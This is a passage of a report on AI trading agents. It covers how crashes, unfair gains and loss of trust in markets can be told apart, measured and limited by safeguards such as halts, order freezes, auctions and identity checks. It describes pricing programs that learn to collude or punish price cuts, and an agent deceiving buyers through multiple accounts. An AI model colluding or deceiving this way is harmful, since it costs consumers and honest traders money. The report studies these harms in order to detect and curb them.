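The other two causes are probably more powerful when people don't know who is trading. Chiodo and Müller point out that few standards require anyone to disclose the use of AI, and that even a company deploying an algorithm may not know which others are operating around it. They expect harmful interactions to erode public trust, but offer no measurements. Their point about visibility suggests that people trust the market more than they should while a harm stays hidden, as the owners of weak agents in Project Deal may have done, and that once it comes to light, people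 avoid all traders because they can't tell which were responsible. Similarly, Akerlof's buyers offer one price for every car because they can't tell which are good, and clients left honest advisers after the Madoff fraud.

### Justified and lingering distrust

Distrust protects people when cheating is as common as they believe. In the model of Guiso and colleagues, if the true chance of total loss is 10%, $10,000 invested for a year becomes $10,080 on average in shares and $10,500 in bonds. A suspicious investor, who buys bonds, is then $420 better off on average than a trusting one, who buys shares. If the true chance is only 1%, the shares are worth $11,088 on average, and the suspicious investor is $588 worse off.

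The withdrawals after the Madoff fraud may have begun as the first case and turned into the second. The SEC had missed repeated warnings about Madoff, so investors had reason to think it might have missed other frauds too. But Gurun and colleagues found no sign that the money had returned up to four years later. At the average returns above, $10,000 grows over four years to about $15,700 in shares and $12,200 in bonds, so unnecessary caution would cost an investor about $3,500. Nobody knows how many undiscovered frauds remained, so the investors may have been right to stay away.

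Distrust can outlast its cause because people who have left a market no longer see honest trades there. The hot stove effect in Q-learning programs works the same way. Guiso and colleagues add that deeply distrustful people may also dismiss reassuring information. An agent could in principle return sooner than a person because its owner or provider can give it an up-to-date fraud rate, but the owner would have to believe the figure.

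Distrust can destroy a market even when it is justified. Akerlof's buyers are right about the average car and refuse to pay more than it is worth, but together they drive out sellers whose cars they would have liked to own. Being more trusting would only expose these buyers to losses. The good sellers will return only if buyers can recognise quality or if cheating becomes rarer, for example because identity checks stop one deceiver from posing as nine sellers.

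## What evidence would tell the three harms apart?

People may leave a market because they distrust it or because they have lost money. Trading volume falls in both cases, so volume alone can't show which harm has occurred. A useful measure changes a lot under one harm and little under the other two.

| Harm | Speed | What prices do | Who loses | What reverses | Best measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
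| Crash | Minutes | Plunge, then mostly recover | People whose shares sold near the bottom | Most of the fall in price | Offers left in the order book, and the number of accounts selling |
| Unfair distribution | Trade by trade, for months or years | Usually stay calm | Owners of slower or weaker agents, and customers of colluding sellers | Nothing, unless the agents or the rules change | Results of similar trades, by type of agent |
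| Loss of trust | Days to begin, possibly years to end | May recover completely | Honest traders, and people who miss good investments | Prices and trading costs, but not participation | People still taking part after costs have recovered |

### Signs of a crash

The clearest sign of a crash is a loss of depth, which is the number of shares that others are offering to buy or sell close to the current price. After ordinary bad news, buyers usually make new offers at lower prices, so people who want to sell still can. In a crash the offers disappear, as they did in May 2010.

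The number of accounts selling helps show how the fall spread. Heavy selling by one account suggests a large investor or a faulty program like Knight Capital's. If thousands of small accounts sell within minutes and hardly any buy, they are probably reacting to something they have in common.

A quick recovery suggests the shares had not become less valuable. But agents can sell too much after true news, as they did in Wang and Saxena's simulation, so an investigator should check where the price settles. If a share falls from $100 to $82 and settles at $92, news may explain $8 of the fall, and the other $10 is overshoot.

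Establishing that no news explains a fall is harder. *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes* (2021) compares price jumps that came soon after news with jumps that didn't. Volatility began to rise up to 75 minutes before the jumps without news, and the order book thinned slightly in the last 15 minutes. Volatility also took longer to return to normal after these jumps, perhaps because they leave doubts about the price that news would settle. Volatility can therefore stay high for hours after the price has recovered.

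*Riding Wavelets* (2024) describes a way to sort price jumps by comparing volatility before and after each one. A surprise announcement produces a burst of activity with little beforehand, while a jump that traders generate among themselves builds up and declines more evenly. The method can mistake a news-driven jump for a trader-generated one if the news database is incomplete, or if traders expected the announcement or heard it early. False headlines would probably cause the opposite mistake. Because they come as a surprise, a crash like the one in Wang and Saxena's simulation would look like a response to real news until the price recovered.

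### Measuring unequal gains

Evidence of unfair gains comes mainly from calm days. An investigator checks whether owners who make similar trades consistently get different results when they use different types of agent.

In financial markets, markouts can measure this difference. A markout compares the price shortly after a trade with the price paid. Suppose an agent buys 1,000 shares at $10.02, and ten seconds later the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell is $10.05. The buyer's markout is 3 cents a share, or $30 in total, and the seller's is minus $30. Three cents is about 30 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) of the price paid. If the midpoint had instead been $10.01, the buyer's markout would have been minus one cent a share, the ordinary cost of accepting a market maker's offer.

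A single markout is weak evidence because prices also move by chance. Suppose chance typically moves a price by 5 basis points in ten seconds. An average over 100 trades then varies by about 0.5 basis points, so a true advantage of 1 basis point is barely detectable. Over 10,000 trades, the average varies by only 0.05 basis points, so the same advantage is easy to detect.

*Public Trader Identity* (Zhai, 2026) calculated markouts for individual traders on Hyperliquid, a cryptocurrency exchange that publishes every order with the address of the wallet behind it. The study measured the price change from the midpoint just before each trade, which leaves out the cost of accepting an offer. It ranked 2,314 active wallets by their average ten-second markout over ten days in July 2026, then ranked them again over the next ten days. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.52. Even if each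 wallet's advantage had been perfectly stable, chance would have kept the correlation below about 0.7, so most of the advantage lasted.

The advantage was concentrated among a few wallets. After adjustments for market, time, order size, volatility and trading costs, the bottom three quarters of wallets had similar markouts, while the top 5% averaged 3.11 basis points, or $3.11 on a $10,000 trade. Zhai also corrected for price moves that benefited everyone by subtracting the average markout of other wallets trading the same asset in the same minute. If the other wallets gained an average of 4 basis points and one agent gained 5, only 1 basis point reflects the agent's own advantage.

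Markouts over several periods can help show whether a trader profits from speed or from better information. A trader who wins a speed race makes the whole gain almost at once, while a trader with better information may gain more as the rest of the market learns the same information. For the top tenth of Hyperliquid wallets, the average markout rose from 1.25 basis points after half a second to 2.11 after ten seconds, and was still high after five minutes. Speed alone doesn't easily explain this pattern, though a trader who keeps buying can also push the price up for a while.

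American investors will be able to see something similar for trading venues and large brokers. Amendments to Rule 605, a disclosure rule, add a measure of what market makers keep after the price has moved, at intervals from 50 milliseconds to five minutes, according to Law360's *SEC Amendments May Launch New Execution Disclosure Era*. But these reports don't sort trades by type of agent, so they can't show whether owners of weaker agents do worse.

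A persistent difference in markouts is evidence of unequal gains, but whether those gains are unfair depends on the standard of fairness. Ordinary goods have no market price ten seconds after a sale, so the equivalent measure is what different agents pay for the same item. Project Deal made that comparison easier by assigning agents at random, whereas in a real market, people who choose expensive agents may also be better at choosing what to buy.

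### Measuring a loss of trust

Someone who stops trading because costs have risen should return when costs fall. If participation stays low after prices, volatility and trading costs have returned to their earlier levels, distrust becomes a more likely explanation.

Some people leave a market even when there has been no scandal. Of the 2,314 active wallets that Zhai ranked, 86.9% traded again in the following ten days, so about 300 didn't. An investigator would have to compare the number of people who leave after a scandal with the usual number, and with the number who leave a similar market that had no scandal. The number of wallets is also an imperfect count of people, because one person can own several or replace an old one.

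Agents make trust even harder to measure because they may keep trading when people would stop. The number of trades can therefore stay steady while owners lose confidence. The number of people who add money or renew an agent's permission to trade is probably a better sign of trust than the number of trades.

### Shared information or herding?

If a thousand agents sell at once, they may all have received the same bad news, or each may be copying the others. The orders look the same in both cases. An investigator with access to the agents can tell which happened by changing the information they receive, much as Hansen and Lee did when they asked each agent what it would do with each of the two signals.

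One could rerun every agent with the real news and a flat price, and then with the real price and no news. An agent that sells only in the first test was reacting to the news, while one that sells only in the second was reacting to other people's trades through the price. The second result may still not be herding, since the software around the model could have sold automatically when losses reached a set limit. The software's log should record whether the model or the limit triggered the sale.

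Another test is to give the same news and prices to a different model. If it also sells, the original model's quirks are unlikely to be the cause. These tests correspond to the three sources of common behaviour in Kohli's model: shared data, shared models and shared automation.

### Skill or collusion?

Skilled traders and colluding ones both make high profits, but a skilled trader's purchases bring the price closer to the asset's value, while colluding speculators trade less and leave the price further from it. In goods markets, investigators can try to find out whether rivals punish a seller for cutting its price.

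Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, combine three tests for programs that sell electricity:

- One program switches to seeking the highest immediate profit. Its rivals should cut their prices, then gradually raise them again.
- The programs learn again with little memory and little weight on future profits. Prices should be lower than before.
- Every program in turn switches to seeking immediate profit. Those that switch first should gain initially, then end up with less than they had.

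The first test alone can mislead. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, 2026) repeated the Q-learning experiment of Calvano and colleagues with 1,024 pairs of programs, and stopped all learning before testing them. When they forced one program to cut its price, its rival cut too in 1,013 pairs, as in the original experiment. But when they forced one program to raise its price, which helps its rival, the rival still cut its price in 960 pairs. Because rivals usually cut their prices after either change, their response doesn't look like a rule for deterring undercutting.

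The researchers then calculated the best strategy against each program's fixed behaviour. A single price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, but the best strategy raised profits by 17.5% on average. The programs had therefore kept prices high even though some forms of undercutting were profitable, because they stopped experimenting before they found one.

This weakens the case that the original programs learned to punish, but doesn't settle it, because a real rival would go on learning and might respond to the better strategy. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also kept the weight on future profits at 0.95, so they didn't test the earlier finding that programs that put little weight on future profits compete. In another experiment, *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), some programs did learn to punish, and the profitable price cuts usually gained less than 1%. That experiment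 tested simple one-period cuts, which were also rarely profitable in the audit.

An outsider who sees only market prices can't run any of these tests. If sellers never cut their prices, the outsider can't see how rivals would respond to a cut, and when prices do change, the cause may be demand. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) notes that an authority's chances of detecting collusion depend on how much it can see, and that even source code and training data may be hard to interpret. A practical substitute is to wait for software faults that make one seller's price jump up or down, because its rivals' reactions to both kinds of jump may be informative.

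### Distrust or a sensible response to losses?

People who lose half their savings have less to invest, even if they still trust the market. The most useful comparison is therefore with people who lost nothing, as in the study of the Madoff fraud.

If a crash shows that crashes are more likely than people thought, avoiding the market can be sensible even for someone who has lost nothing. Participation figures don't show whether people are staying away for this reason or out of excessive fear. An investigator could ask people how likely they think they are to be cheated or caught in a crash, and compare their answers with how often each actually happens.

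### AI or another cause?

Replaying a market fall without AI agents can show whether they made it worse. In Kohli's replays of past crises, the answer depended heavily on the measure used. In the 2008 replay, the simulated agents lowered prices by as much as 6 percentage points at one stage, but the market's lowest point was slightly higher with them than without them. In the 2018 replay, they deepened the fall by 0.9 points, but the margin of error was 1.5 points, so their true effect could have been zero.

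A replay also requires an assumption about how everyone else would have behaved. If the agents hadn't sold, market makers might have kept trading, or human investors might have panicked later. The Bank for International Settlements and two central banks are preparing a controlled comparison called *Project Logos*, which was still under way in June 2026. It will test rule-based and language-model asset managers in the same simulated market.

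Outages let researchers compare real markets with and without AI agents, because agents stop making decisions when they can't reach the model they run on. Wu (2026), in *AIDA*, matched thousands of AI outages with the activity of automated traders on Ethereum, a public blockchain. On the day of an eight-hour outage, the number of addresses releasing new trading programs fell to about two thirds of its normal level. Programs that were already running kept trading as usual.

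These traders apparently used AI to write their programs but not to run them, as one would expect in a market too fast for language models. An investigator tracing one of these trades might therefore find that no model was involved at the time, even though a model had written the code.

Ordinary investors may depend on AI more directly. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that share trading fell markedly during ChatGPT outages, especially in companies with recent news. But fewer trades don't necessarily mean a calmer market. Outages are brief, and if heavy use on a busy news day causes one, comparing that day with an ordinary day is misleading.

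### A forecast from the agents' total trading

All of these tests come after the damage. Kohli proposes a fragility index that regulators could calculate beforehand from the agents' combined trades, public share returns and an estimate of price impact:

10,000 × Yσ√s / (1 − k)

Here s measures how much the agents' daily net buying or selling varies, as a fraction of the market's daily trading, σ is the market's daily volatility, and Y is the estimate of price impact. As before, k is the further fall that each unit of fall causes. Kohli estimates k by measuring how far the agents' trades move prices and how strongly the agents trade in response to the previous day's price change, then multiplying the two.

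Suppose Y is 1, volatility is 1% a day, s is 4% and k is close to zero. The index is then 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.2, or 20. It would double to 40 if the agents' trading became four times as variable, if volatility doubled, or if k rose to 0.5.

Kohli tested the index on 240 simulated markets with randomly chosen settings. He measured it over the first two and a half years of each market and used it to forecast the worst agent-driven falls in the next two and a half. He fitted the forecasting formula on 160 markets and tested it on the other 80. The table gives the hold-out R² for those 80 markets. It is 1 for perfect forecasts, about 0 for forecasts no better than a constant guess, and negative for worse ones.

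| Measure | Hold-out R² |
|---|---|
| Fragility index | 0.56 |
| Fragility index without k | 0.56 |
| Variability of the agents' trading | 0.35 |
| Agents' share of the market | 0.23 |
| Correlation of the agents' opinions | 0.12 |
| Provider concentration | −0.01 |

Knowing whether one company supplied most of the agents therefore didn't help forecast a fall in the whole market. The index was useful but imprecise, with an average error of 0.39 percentage points when the typical loss was 0.87 points. Removing k made no difference, because feedback was weak in most of the simulated markets. The index mainly measured how large the agents' trades were compared with what the market could absorb, and it might do worse at forecasting a true cascade.

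The market's overall volatility hardly showed the danger. In one ten-year simulation, it was 19.5% a year without agents and 19.7% when they managed 15% of the market. Volatility averages all days together, so it can hide a few very bad ones. Independent sources of volatility also combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so adding a source of 2.8% would raise the total only from 19.5% to 19.7%.

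All of this evidence comes from simulations. The test markets used the same kind of model that the formula came from, which probably favours the index over the competing forecasts. Kohli also didn't list volatility on its own among those forecasts, so it isn't clear how much of the index's success comes from the agents' trading. Calculating the index for a real market would also require knowing which trades came from agents.

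### Which records exist?

American regulators can use the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades, to see when offers disappeared and which side of the market each order was on. The SEC required the database in 2012 so that it could reconstruct events like the flash crash. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (January 2026) approved changes to the customer information in the database. Brokers no longer have to report customers' names, addresses, birth years or tax numbers, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Approves Tamer Stock Audit Trail for Privacy*.

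In November the SEC proposed to take over the database from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it. Firms would report substantially the same data as now, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), so the change alone would not reveal which orders came from AI agents. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

British rules come closer to identifying an agent. *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*, from Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, requires an investment firm to give each algorithm that makes trading decisions an identifier unique to its set of code or trading strategy. *Identification of the relevant parties* requires trading venues to keep a record of the person or algorithm responsible for each order.

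These codes still don't identify the foundation model. Each firm assigns its own, so two firms whose agents run on the same model would report unrelated codes. ESMA (2020), the European Union's markets regulator, said that a firm using another firm's algorithm should report the person or algorithm within its own firm responsible for that choice, not the supplier's algorithm. The British rule covers algorithms inside the investment firm, so it probably misses an outside agent that a customer connects to a brokerage account.

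A recent reform will let British trading venues mark a decision as human without naming the person, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes policy statement in relation to transaction reporting* (2026). This could help distinguish people's decisions from programs' decisions, but many trades involve both. Robinhood's agents ask for approval by default, and a customer who taps "yes" to every suggestion has only formally made each decision.

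On public blockchains, by contrast, anyone can follow a wallet's trades for years, but the ledger doesn't record who owns the wallet or which AI company the owner uses. Shopping agents leave no shared public record. A marketplace may record which offers an agent rejected, but researchers usually don't have that information, which they need to tell whether the agent overpaid. Reid and colleagues list standards for identifying agents among the missing infrastructure.

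The most important missing evidence is a record of which model, version and instructions produced each trade. Brokers and model providers may have this information in separate logs. Regulators could estimate the effective number of decision-makers without collecting everyone's records, because it depends only on totals. Kohli suggests that each broker add up its agents' trades and that the brokers combine these sums with random noise, so that nobody can work out any one client's trades. In his simulations with 100,000 clients, the noise changed the estimate by only 0.2%, even at the strictest privacy setting. But the brokers would first have to know which clients use agents.

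### An invented episode

Suppose trading in a small company's shares shows all the signs of a crash. The shares trade at $20 until 10:40 one morning, when a fund begins to sell 60,000 of them. By 10:47 the price has fallen 12% to $17.60, and by 11:10 it is back to $19.80. The company has announced nothing. Offers to buy within 1% of the market price drop from 40,000 shares to 2,000, and 2,500 small accounts sell a total of 300,000 shares.

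The broker's logs show that agents ran these accounts. When investigators rerun the agents with the morning's news and a flat price, 3% sell. With the real price and no news, 70% sell, mostly because of automatic loss limits. The agents were therefore reacting to the fall in price, and their models' assessments had little effect.

The investigators next estimate what would have happened without the agents. The fund sold one sixth of the 360,000 shares. If price impact grows with the square root of the amount sold, that sale alone would have lowered the price by 12% × √(1/6), or 4.9%. If impact grows in proportion to the amount sold, it would have lowered the price by 2%. By these estimates, the agents added between 7 and 10 percentage points to the fall, and the feedback multiplier was between 2.4 and 6. Both estimates assume that the same buyers would have been there without the agents.

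The agents' owners sold at an average of $18.40, $1.40 below the price at 11:10, and so lost $420,000 by selling when they did. Most of that money went to the trading firms that bought the shares. The firms took a risk when hardly anyone else would buy, so their profit doesn't show that they have an unfair advantage. The investigators therefore look at the previous 60 calm days. They find no unusual gains by the trading firms, but owners whose agents ran on an older model had markouts 2 basis points worse than those of other owners who gave the same instructions, a difference of $2 on a $10,000 trade. If the broker assigned the older model without telling these owners, that fails the standard of informed consent, and would have even without a crash.

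Before the crash, 8,000 of the broker's customers traded small companies' shares each month. Three months later, only 6,600 did, although trading costs had returned to normal within a week. At a similar broker whose customers weren't involved, the number fell from 8,000 to 7,800, so the crash probably accounts for about 1,200 of the 1,400 who left. Of the customers who left, 1,000 had never owned the share, so their own losses can't explain why they stopped. Distrust is the most likely reason, but the investigators would have to ask them whether they feared being cheated or just another crash.

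## Which safeguards reduce which harm, and what do they cost?

Trading halts and changes to agents' selling rules can limit crashes, frequent auctions can remove the profit from trading faster than others, and identity checks can make fraud harder. No safeguard reduces all three harms, and some reduce one but make another worse. Most of the test results come from simulations in which traders can't adapt to a new safeguard, so the results probably overstate how well the safeguards work.

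### Halts for a whole market and for one share

A circuit breaker automatically halts trading when prices move too far. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13%. A 20% fall ends trading for the day. On 6 May 2010 the lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, which fell only about 9%, so the circuit breaker had no effect. The exchanges adopted the present thresholds in 2013.

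Another rule, Limit Up-Limit Down, covers individual stocks. It bars trades in a large company's stock at prices more than 5% above or below its average price over the past five minutes. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading in that stock stops for five minutes. The rule would have prevented the one-cent trades in Accenture.

Wang and Saxena added this pause to their simulated market. After the false headline, it did not trigger in any of 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, even though 400 DeepSeek agents still pushed the price down by 8.2%. It didn't trigger because the average falls along with the price. For example, if a share stays at $100 for one minute and then drops steadily to $92 over the next four, it averages $96 during the drop and $96.80 over all five minutes. The bottom of the band is then $91.96, so the price has fallen 8% without reaching it.

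The pause did help against the largest sale, when the price fell faster. Trading paused twice per run, and DeepSeek agents deepened the fall to 12.9%, compared with 17.3% without pauses.

### When a halt speeds up selling

A halt can also make people sell earlier. If trading stops at a 7% fall and the market is already down 6%, an owner who needs to sell today will sell now, before a halt can prevent it. Her sale brings the halt closer for everyone else. Economists call this the magnet effect. AI agents would have the exact threshold and could all calculate how close the market was to it, so they might start the rush to sell sooner than people would.

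The best-known example is China's rule of January 2016, which halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. On 7 January the market fell 5%, and within minutes of reopening after the halt it was down 7%, less than half an hour into the day. The regulator suspended the rule that evening. The rule was not the only cause, because investors were also worried about the Chinese currency, but sellers knew that a further fall of two percentage points would close the market. The American thresholds are further apart. They triggered halts on four days in March 2020, and prices did not reach the next threshold on any of those days.

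Halting trading in individual securities can separate prices that normally move together. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading in individual securities nearly 1,300 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds. An arbitrageur who can't be sure of trading both a fund and the shares it holds will stay out of the market, and the fund loses some of its buyers. The halt in sterling futures had a similar effect during the pound's crash in 2016.

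### Stopping the agents instead of the market

Wang and Saxena also tested controls that restrict the agents while leaving the market open. None of these controls relies on the language model to decide when to stop.

- An order freeze blocks new orders from the agents for ten minutes if the price falls, within a minute, by more than three times its typical one-minute movement. At the simulation's level of noise, that is roughly 20 cents on a $100 share.
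- A loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of the value of a full position. The researchers combined it with a cap on the number of shares an agent could hold.
- A source check lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.

With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price fell on average by these amounts:

| Control | False headline | Sale of 120,000 shares | Sale of 220,000 shares |
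|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Order freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Loss limit and cap | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Source check | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The freeze does better than the exchange pause partly because it starts much earlier. It also leaves the value traders free to buy, whereas a pause stops both buyers and sellers. The freeze would help less in a market where agents were among the main buyers, as Gemini agents sometimes were after prices fell.

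The loss limit reacts late to a false headline because agents sell before they have lost anything. With the limit in place, 6% of headline runs still ended in a crash. The source check doesn't help when agents react to prices, and it can fail if one outlet copies another. When it failed for half of the 400 agents, the headline crashed the market in 88% of runs. The false Emulex release came through a wire service and the false White House report came through the Associated Press's own account, so checking the sender's name would probably not have stopped either one.

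In this market, a loss limit was far more dangerous when it made agents sell than when it made them stop trading. When the researchers replaced the limit with a stop-loss, which sells the shares at a 3% loss, 400 of 450 shocks ended with the price down by more than half. The first sales pushed other agents past 3%, and their sales pushed still others past it. The freeze didn't prevent this because stop-loss orders bypassed it. "Sell if I lose 3%" is probably a more natural instruction for an owner to give than "stop trading if I lose 3%".

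An agent that stops trading leaves its owner holding a falling share. In the simulation, this was usually an advantage. Even when the share's underlying value fell 8%, owners of uncontrolled agents ended up 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind someone who simply held. But the value fell only once and did not change again. If the company had been heading for bankruptcy, an owner unable to sell would have been better off with the stop-loss.

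False alarms are another drawback of the freeze. In an hour without a shock, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average and 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times. Raising the threshold from three to five times the typical movement reduced these figures to 0.2 and 1.5. With the higher threshold and the loss limit together, falls stayed within 1.5 points of those in a market without agents.

The law already requires similar controls for older kinds of automated trading. The SEC's Rule 15c3-5 makes brokers block orders above pre-set credit or capital limits, and European Union rules require algorithmic traders to keep a kill switch that can cancel all their outstanding orders. Yet none of the seven academic trading agents with published code enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. A broker's checks might not make up for that, because each simulated agent sold only about $30,000 of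 shares. An order that small looks harmless on its own, even if it is one of 400 that arrive within four minutes.

### Varied rules and slower selling

Kohli tried to stop agents from selling at the same moment. One measure gives their risk rules different settings, and another spreads each trade over five days. A third caps the agents' combined trading at 10% of a day's normal volume once it passes 20%. He compared these measures with changes to the agents' opinions, in a market where agents managed 5% of the money:

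| Change | Worst five-day falls | Clients' yearly return, adjusted for risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | +0.2% | +0.03 points |
| Much more personal advice | +6% | +0.41 points |
| Strong random noise in agents' opinions | +12% | −2.26 points |
| Trades spread over five days | −24% | +0.40 points |
| Different settings for risk rules | −52% | −0.02 points |
| Cap on agents' trading | −35% | 0.00 points |
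| Last three combined | −63% | +0.36 points |

Used separately, the three measures reduced the falls to 76%, 48% and 65% of their original size. If they worked independently, combining them would reduce the falls to 24%, a cut of 76%. The actual cut was 63%, presumably because the measures prevent some of the same sales. The cap limited trading on 14.6% of days when used alone, but on only 0.7% when combined with the other two measures. A tighter cap alone cut the falls by 59%, almost as much as the combination, but it limited trading on more than half of all days.

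The combination reduced the worst falls by 59% to 70% under 14 other sets of assumptions. Its benefit to clients was much less certain, so Kohli concludes only that it had no measurable cost for them. In his replay of 2020, the combination reduced the agents' extra damage from 8.6 percentage points to 2.5, with a margin of error of 2.6 points.

Using more model providers had almost no effect, though it is still worth doing to guard against a fault in a single model. Adding random noise backfired because it made agents trade far more, up to 11 times their holdings a year.

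The best remedy depends on the selling rule. When every agent sold in response to volatility, giving agents different settings cut the worst falls by 65%, while slowing their trading cut them by 19%. When every agent sold after losses, slower trading cut the worst falls by 34%, and the effect of different settings was too small to distinguish from zero. Slower selling also has limits when trading plays out over minutes. In Wang and Saxena's market, splitting each sale into four orders prevented crashes with 200 agents, but with 400 agents the headline still crashed the market every time.

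If agents have different settings, two clients who want the same protection may get different levels of it. One agent might sell at a 13% loss and the other at 17%, and one client will do worse because of a difference that neither chose. A broker could tell clients about this, but few would probably understand why their limit differed from a friend's.

Slower trading makes agents easier to exploit. If an agent sells a fifth of its shares each day for five days, a faster trader who recognises the pattern on the first day can sell before the other four sales. Other traders anticipated portfolio insurers' sales in much the same way in 1987. Kohli's model contains no traders who do this, and he acknowledges that they could change his results in either direction. Their absence is the main reason to doubt that the 63% reduction would hold in a real market.

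### Auctions instead of races

The frequent auctions that Budish and colleagues propose would remove most of the reward for being first. In the earlier race, five firms tried to buy 1,000 shares from a market maker at $10.02 after their value had risen to $10.06, and the first to arrive gained $40 at her expense. In an auction, the exchange collects orders for a tenth of a second and then sets one price for all of them. She usually has time to withdraw her offer. But suppose she doesn't, and each of the five firms bids for 1,000 shares. Two bid $10.06, two bid $10.05 and one bids $10.04:

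| Price | Shares wanted | Shares offered |
|---|---|---|
| $10.04 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| $10.05 | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| $10.06 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| $10.07 | 0 | 1,000 |

The exchange chooses $10.06, the highest price at which buyers want all the shares on offer, and divides the shares between the two highest bidders. The market maker receives $10,060 instead of $10,020. She has lost nothing, so she doesn't need to recover $40 from her ordinary customers.

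With ten auctions a second, being slightly faster rarely helps. A lead of 10 microseconds, as in the London races, matters only if the news arrives in the last 10 microseconds before an auction, which happens about one time in 10,000.

Waiting a tenth of a second for an auction makes almost no difference to an ordinary investor. Arbitrageurs would have more trouble, because auctions on two exchanges may not close at the same moment, which could leave them with only half of a trade. Exchanges earn money by selling fast connections, so they have little reason to switch to auctions. Taiwan's stock exchange ran auctions every five seconds for years, then moved to continuous trading in March 2020.

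Auctions protect slow traders only when several fast ones compete. If only one firm's agent has processed the news, nobody bids against it, and it may still buy the shares at close to $10.02. Auctions also do little against a crash. Agents selling over four minutes would sell across 2,400 auctions, and the price would fall in each.

A similar rule could help shopping agents, which tend to accept the first offer. A marketplace could hold all offers for a minute and deliver them together, so an agent would see the $17 meal next to the $23 one. Researchers would need to test whether agents then choose well, because longer lists of businesses led some models to choose worse.

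### Identity checks, reputation and privacy

Checking who owns each account would have stopped the deceiver in the Lemon Market from running nine accounts at once and replacing any whose reputation was ruined. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, lists similar rules for payments. For example, owners would have to register the wallets their agents control, and authorities could cap an agent's spending or cut the agent off in an emergency.

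Reputation scores need less information about people, but their effectiveness depends on how the market treats newcomers. If new accounts in the Lemon Market had started at 0.5 instead of 0.8, and buyers had refused sellers below 0.7, a new account would have been useless to the deceiver, but an honest newcomer couldn't have made a first sale either.

Newcomers could instead pay a deposit, which they get back after several good sales. To deter fraud, the deposit has to be larger than the profit from cheating. Selling a $5,000 car for $45,000 brings in an extra $40,000, and few honest sellers could afford a deposit that large. For a $20 item, a $20 deposit might be enough. Identity checks are therefore easiest to justify for expensive goods.

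They also reduce people's privacy, which can be worth money in a market. A seller who recognises a buyer from earlier purchases knows what that buyer paid before, which may reveal almost as much as an agent that discloses its owner's budget. A marketplace can reduce this problem by checking identities itself and showing other traders only that an account is genuine and how its past sales went. But the marketplace then holds a record of who bought what, which someone could steal or misuse. American regulators recently removed customers' names from their audit trail to protect privacy, even though this gave them less information.

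Protecting privacy weakens oversight less when regulators need only totals. Kohli tested his cap on agents' trading with the noisy broker totals described earlier. The cap reduced the worst falls in these runs by 41% with exact figures, but by only 24% with 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting. In that second case, false alarms also raised the share of days with limited trading by 23.4 percentage points. With ten million clients, the noise made no difference. But regulators can't use totals to identify a fraudulent seller.

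### Safeguards that work against each other

A rule that saves sellers from ruin can have the same effect on buyers as a cartel. In the market with five shops, a marketplace could end price wars by setting a minimum price. A minimum of $1, the cost of stock, would be too low because the shops break even at about $1.33. With a minimum of $2 and customers shared equally, every shop makes a profit of $4 a day and none fails. But the 30 daily customers together pay $20 more than they would at the break-even price, and the shops keep all of it as profit. Most countries' competition laws would forbid the shops from agreeing on the $2 price themselves.

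Showing customers more prices gets them better deals, because a shop has little reason to cut its price if customers look at only one shop. But in the same experiment, more comparison put more shops out of business, which left the survivors free to charge more. Making it easy for new sellers to enter is probably safer than a price floor, since newcomers could undercut a survivor that charged too much.

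Public records of who made each trade have a similar drawback. They help investigators and help buyers avoid cheats, but they could also help programs that keep profits high by punishing rivals. The records would reveal heavy trading even more clearly than the price moves that triggered punishment in Dou and colleagues' experiments.

### What regulators have said

The Bank of England has gone from watching for problems to discussing market-wide controls in about a year. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech from May 2024, considered how AI trading models might threaten financial stability. Jonathan Hall is an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank's committee for risks to the whole financial system. On 15 October 2025, Hall told members of Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time, according to Commons, in *BOE Currently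 Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. He said the Bank's job was to monitor, and that it would raise any concerns with the firms involved before going to regulators.

Parliament's Treasury Committee called this approach "wait and see". Breeden (2026) rejected that description in a letter of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank was already preparing simulations to test herding among AI agents.

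On 30 June 2026, Breeden asked whether markets need something like circuit breakers or kill switches to limit or stop trading everywhere if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She also asked whether public policy goals could be built into agents' objectives. She presented both as research questions, not proposals. A market-wide kill switch would have the same weakness as an exchange pause, because it would also stop any agents that were buying.

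The Bank of England's *Speeches* page lists a speech by Hall on 11 November 2026 called "Principals and Agents". *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports his warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity. This is compatible with what he said in 2025, since he was now describing what agents could do, not what they had done.

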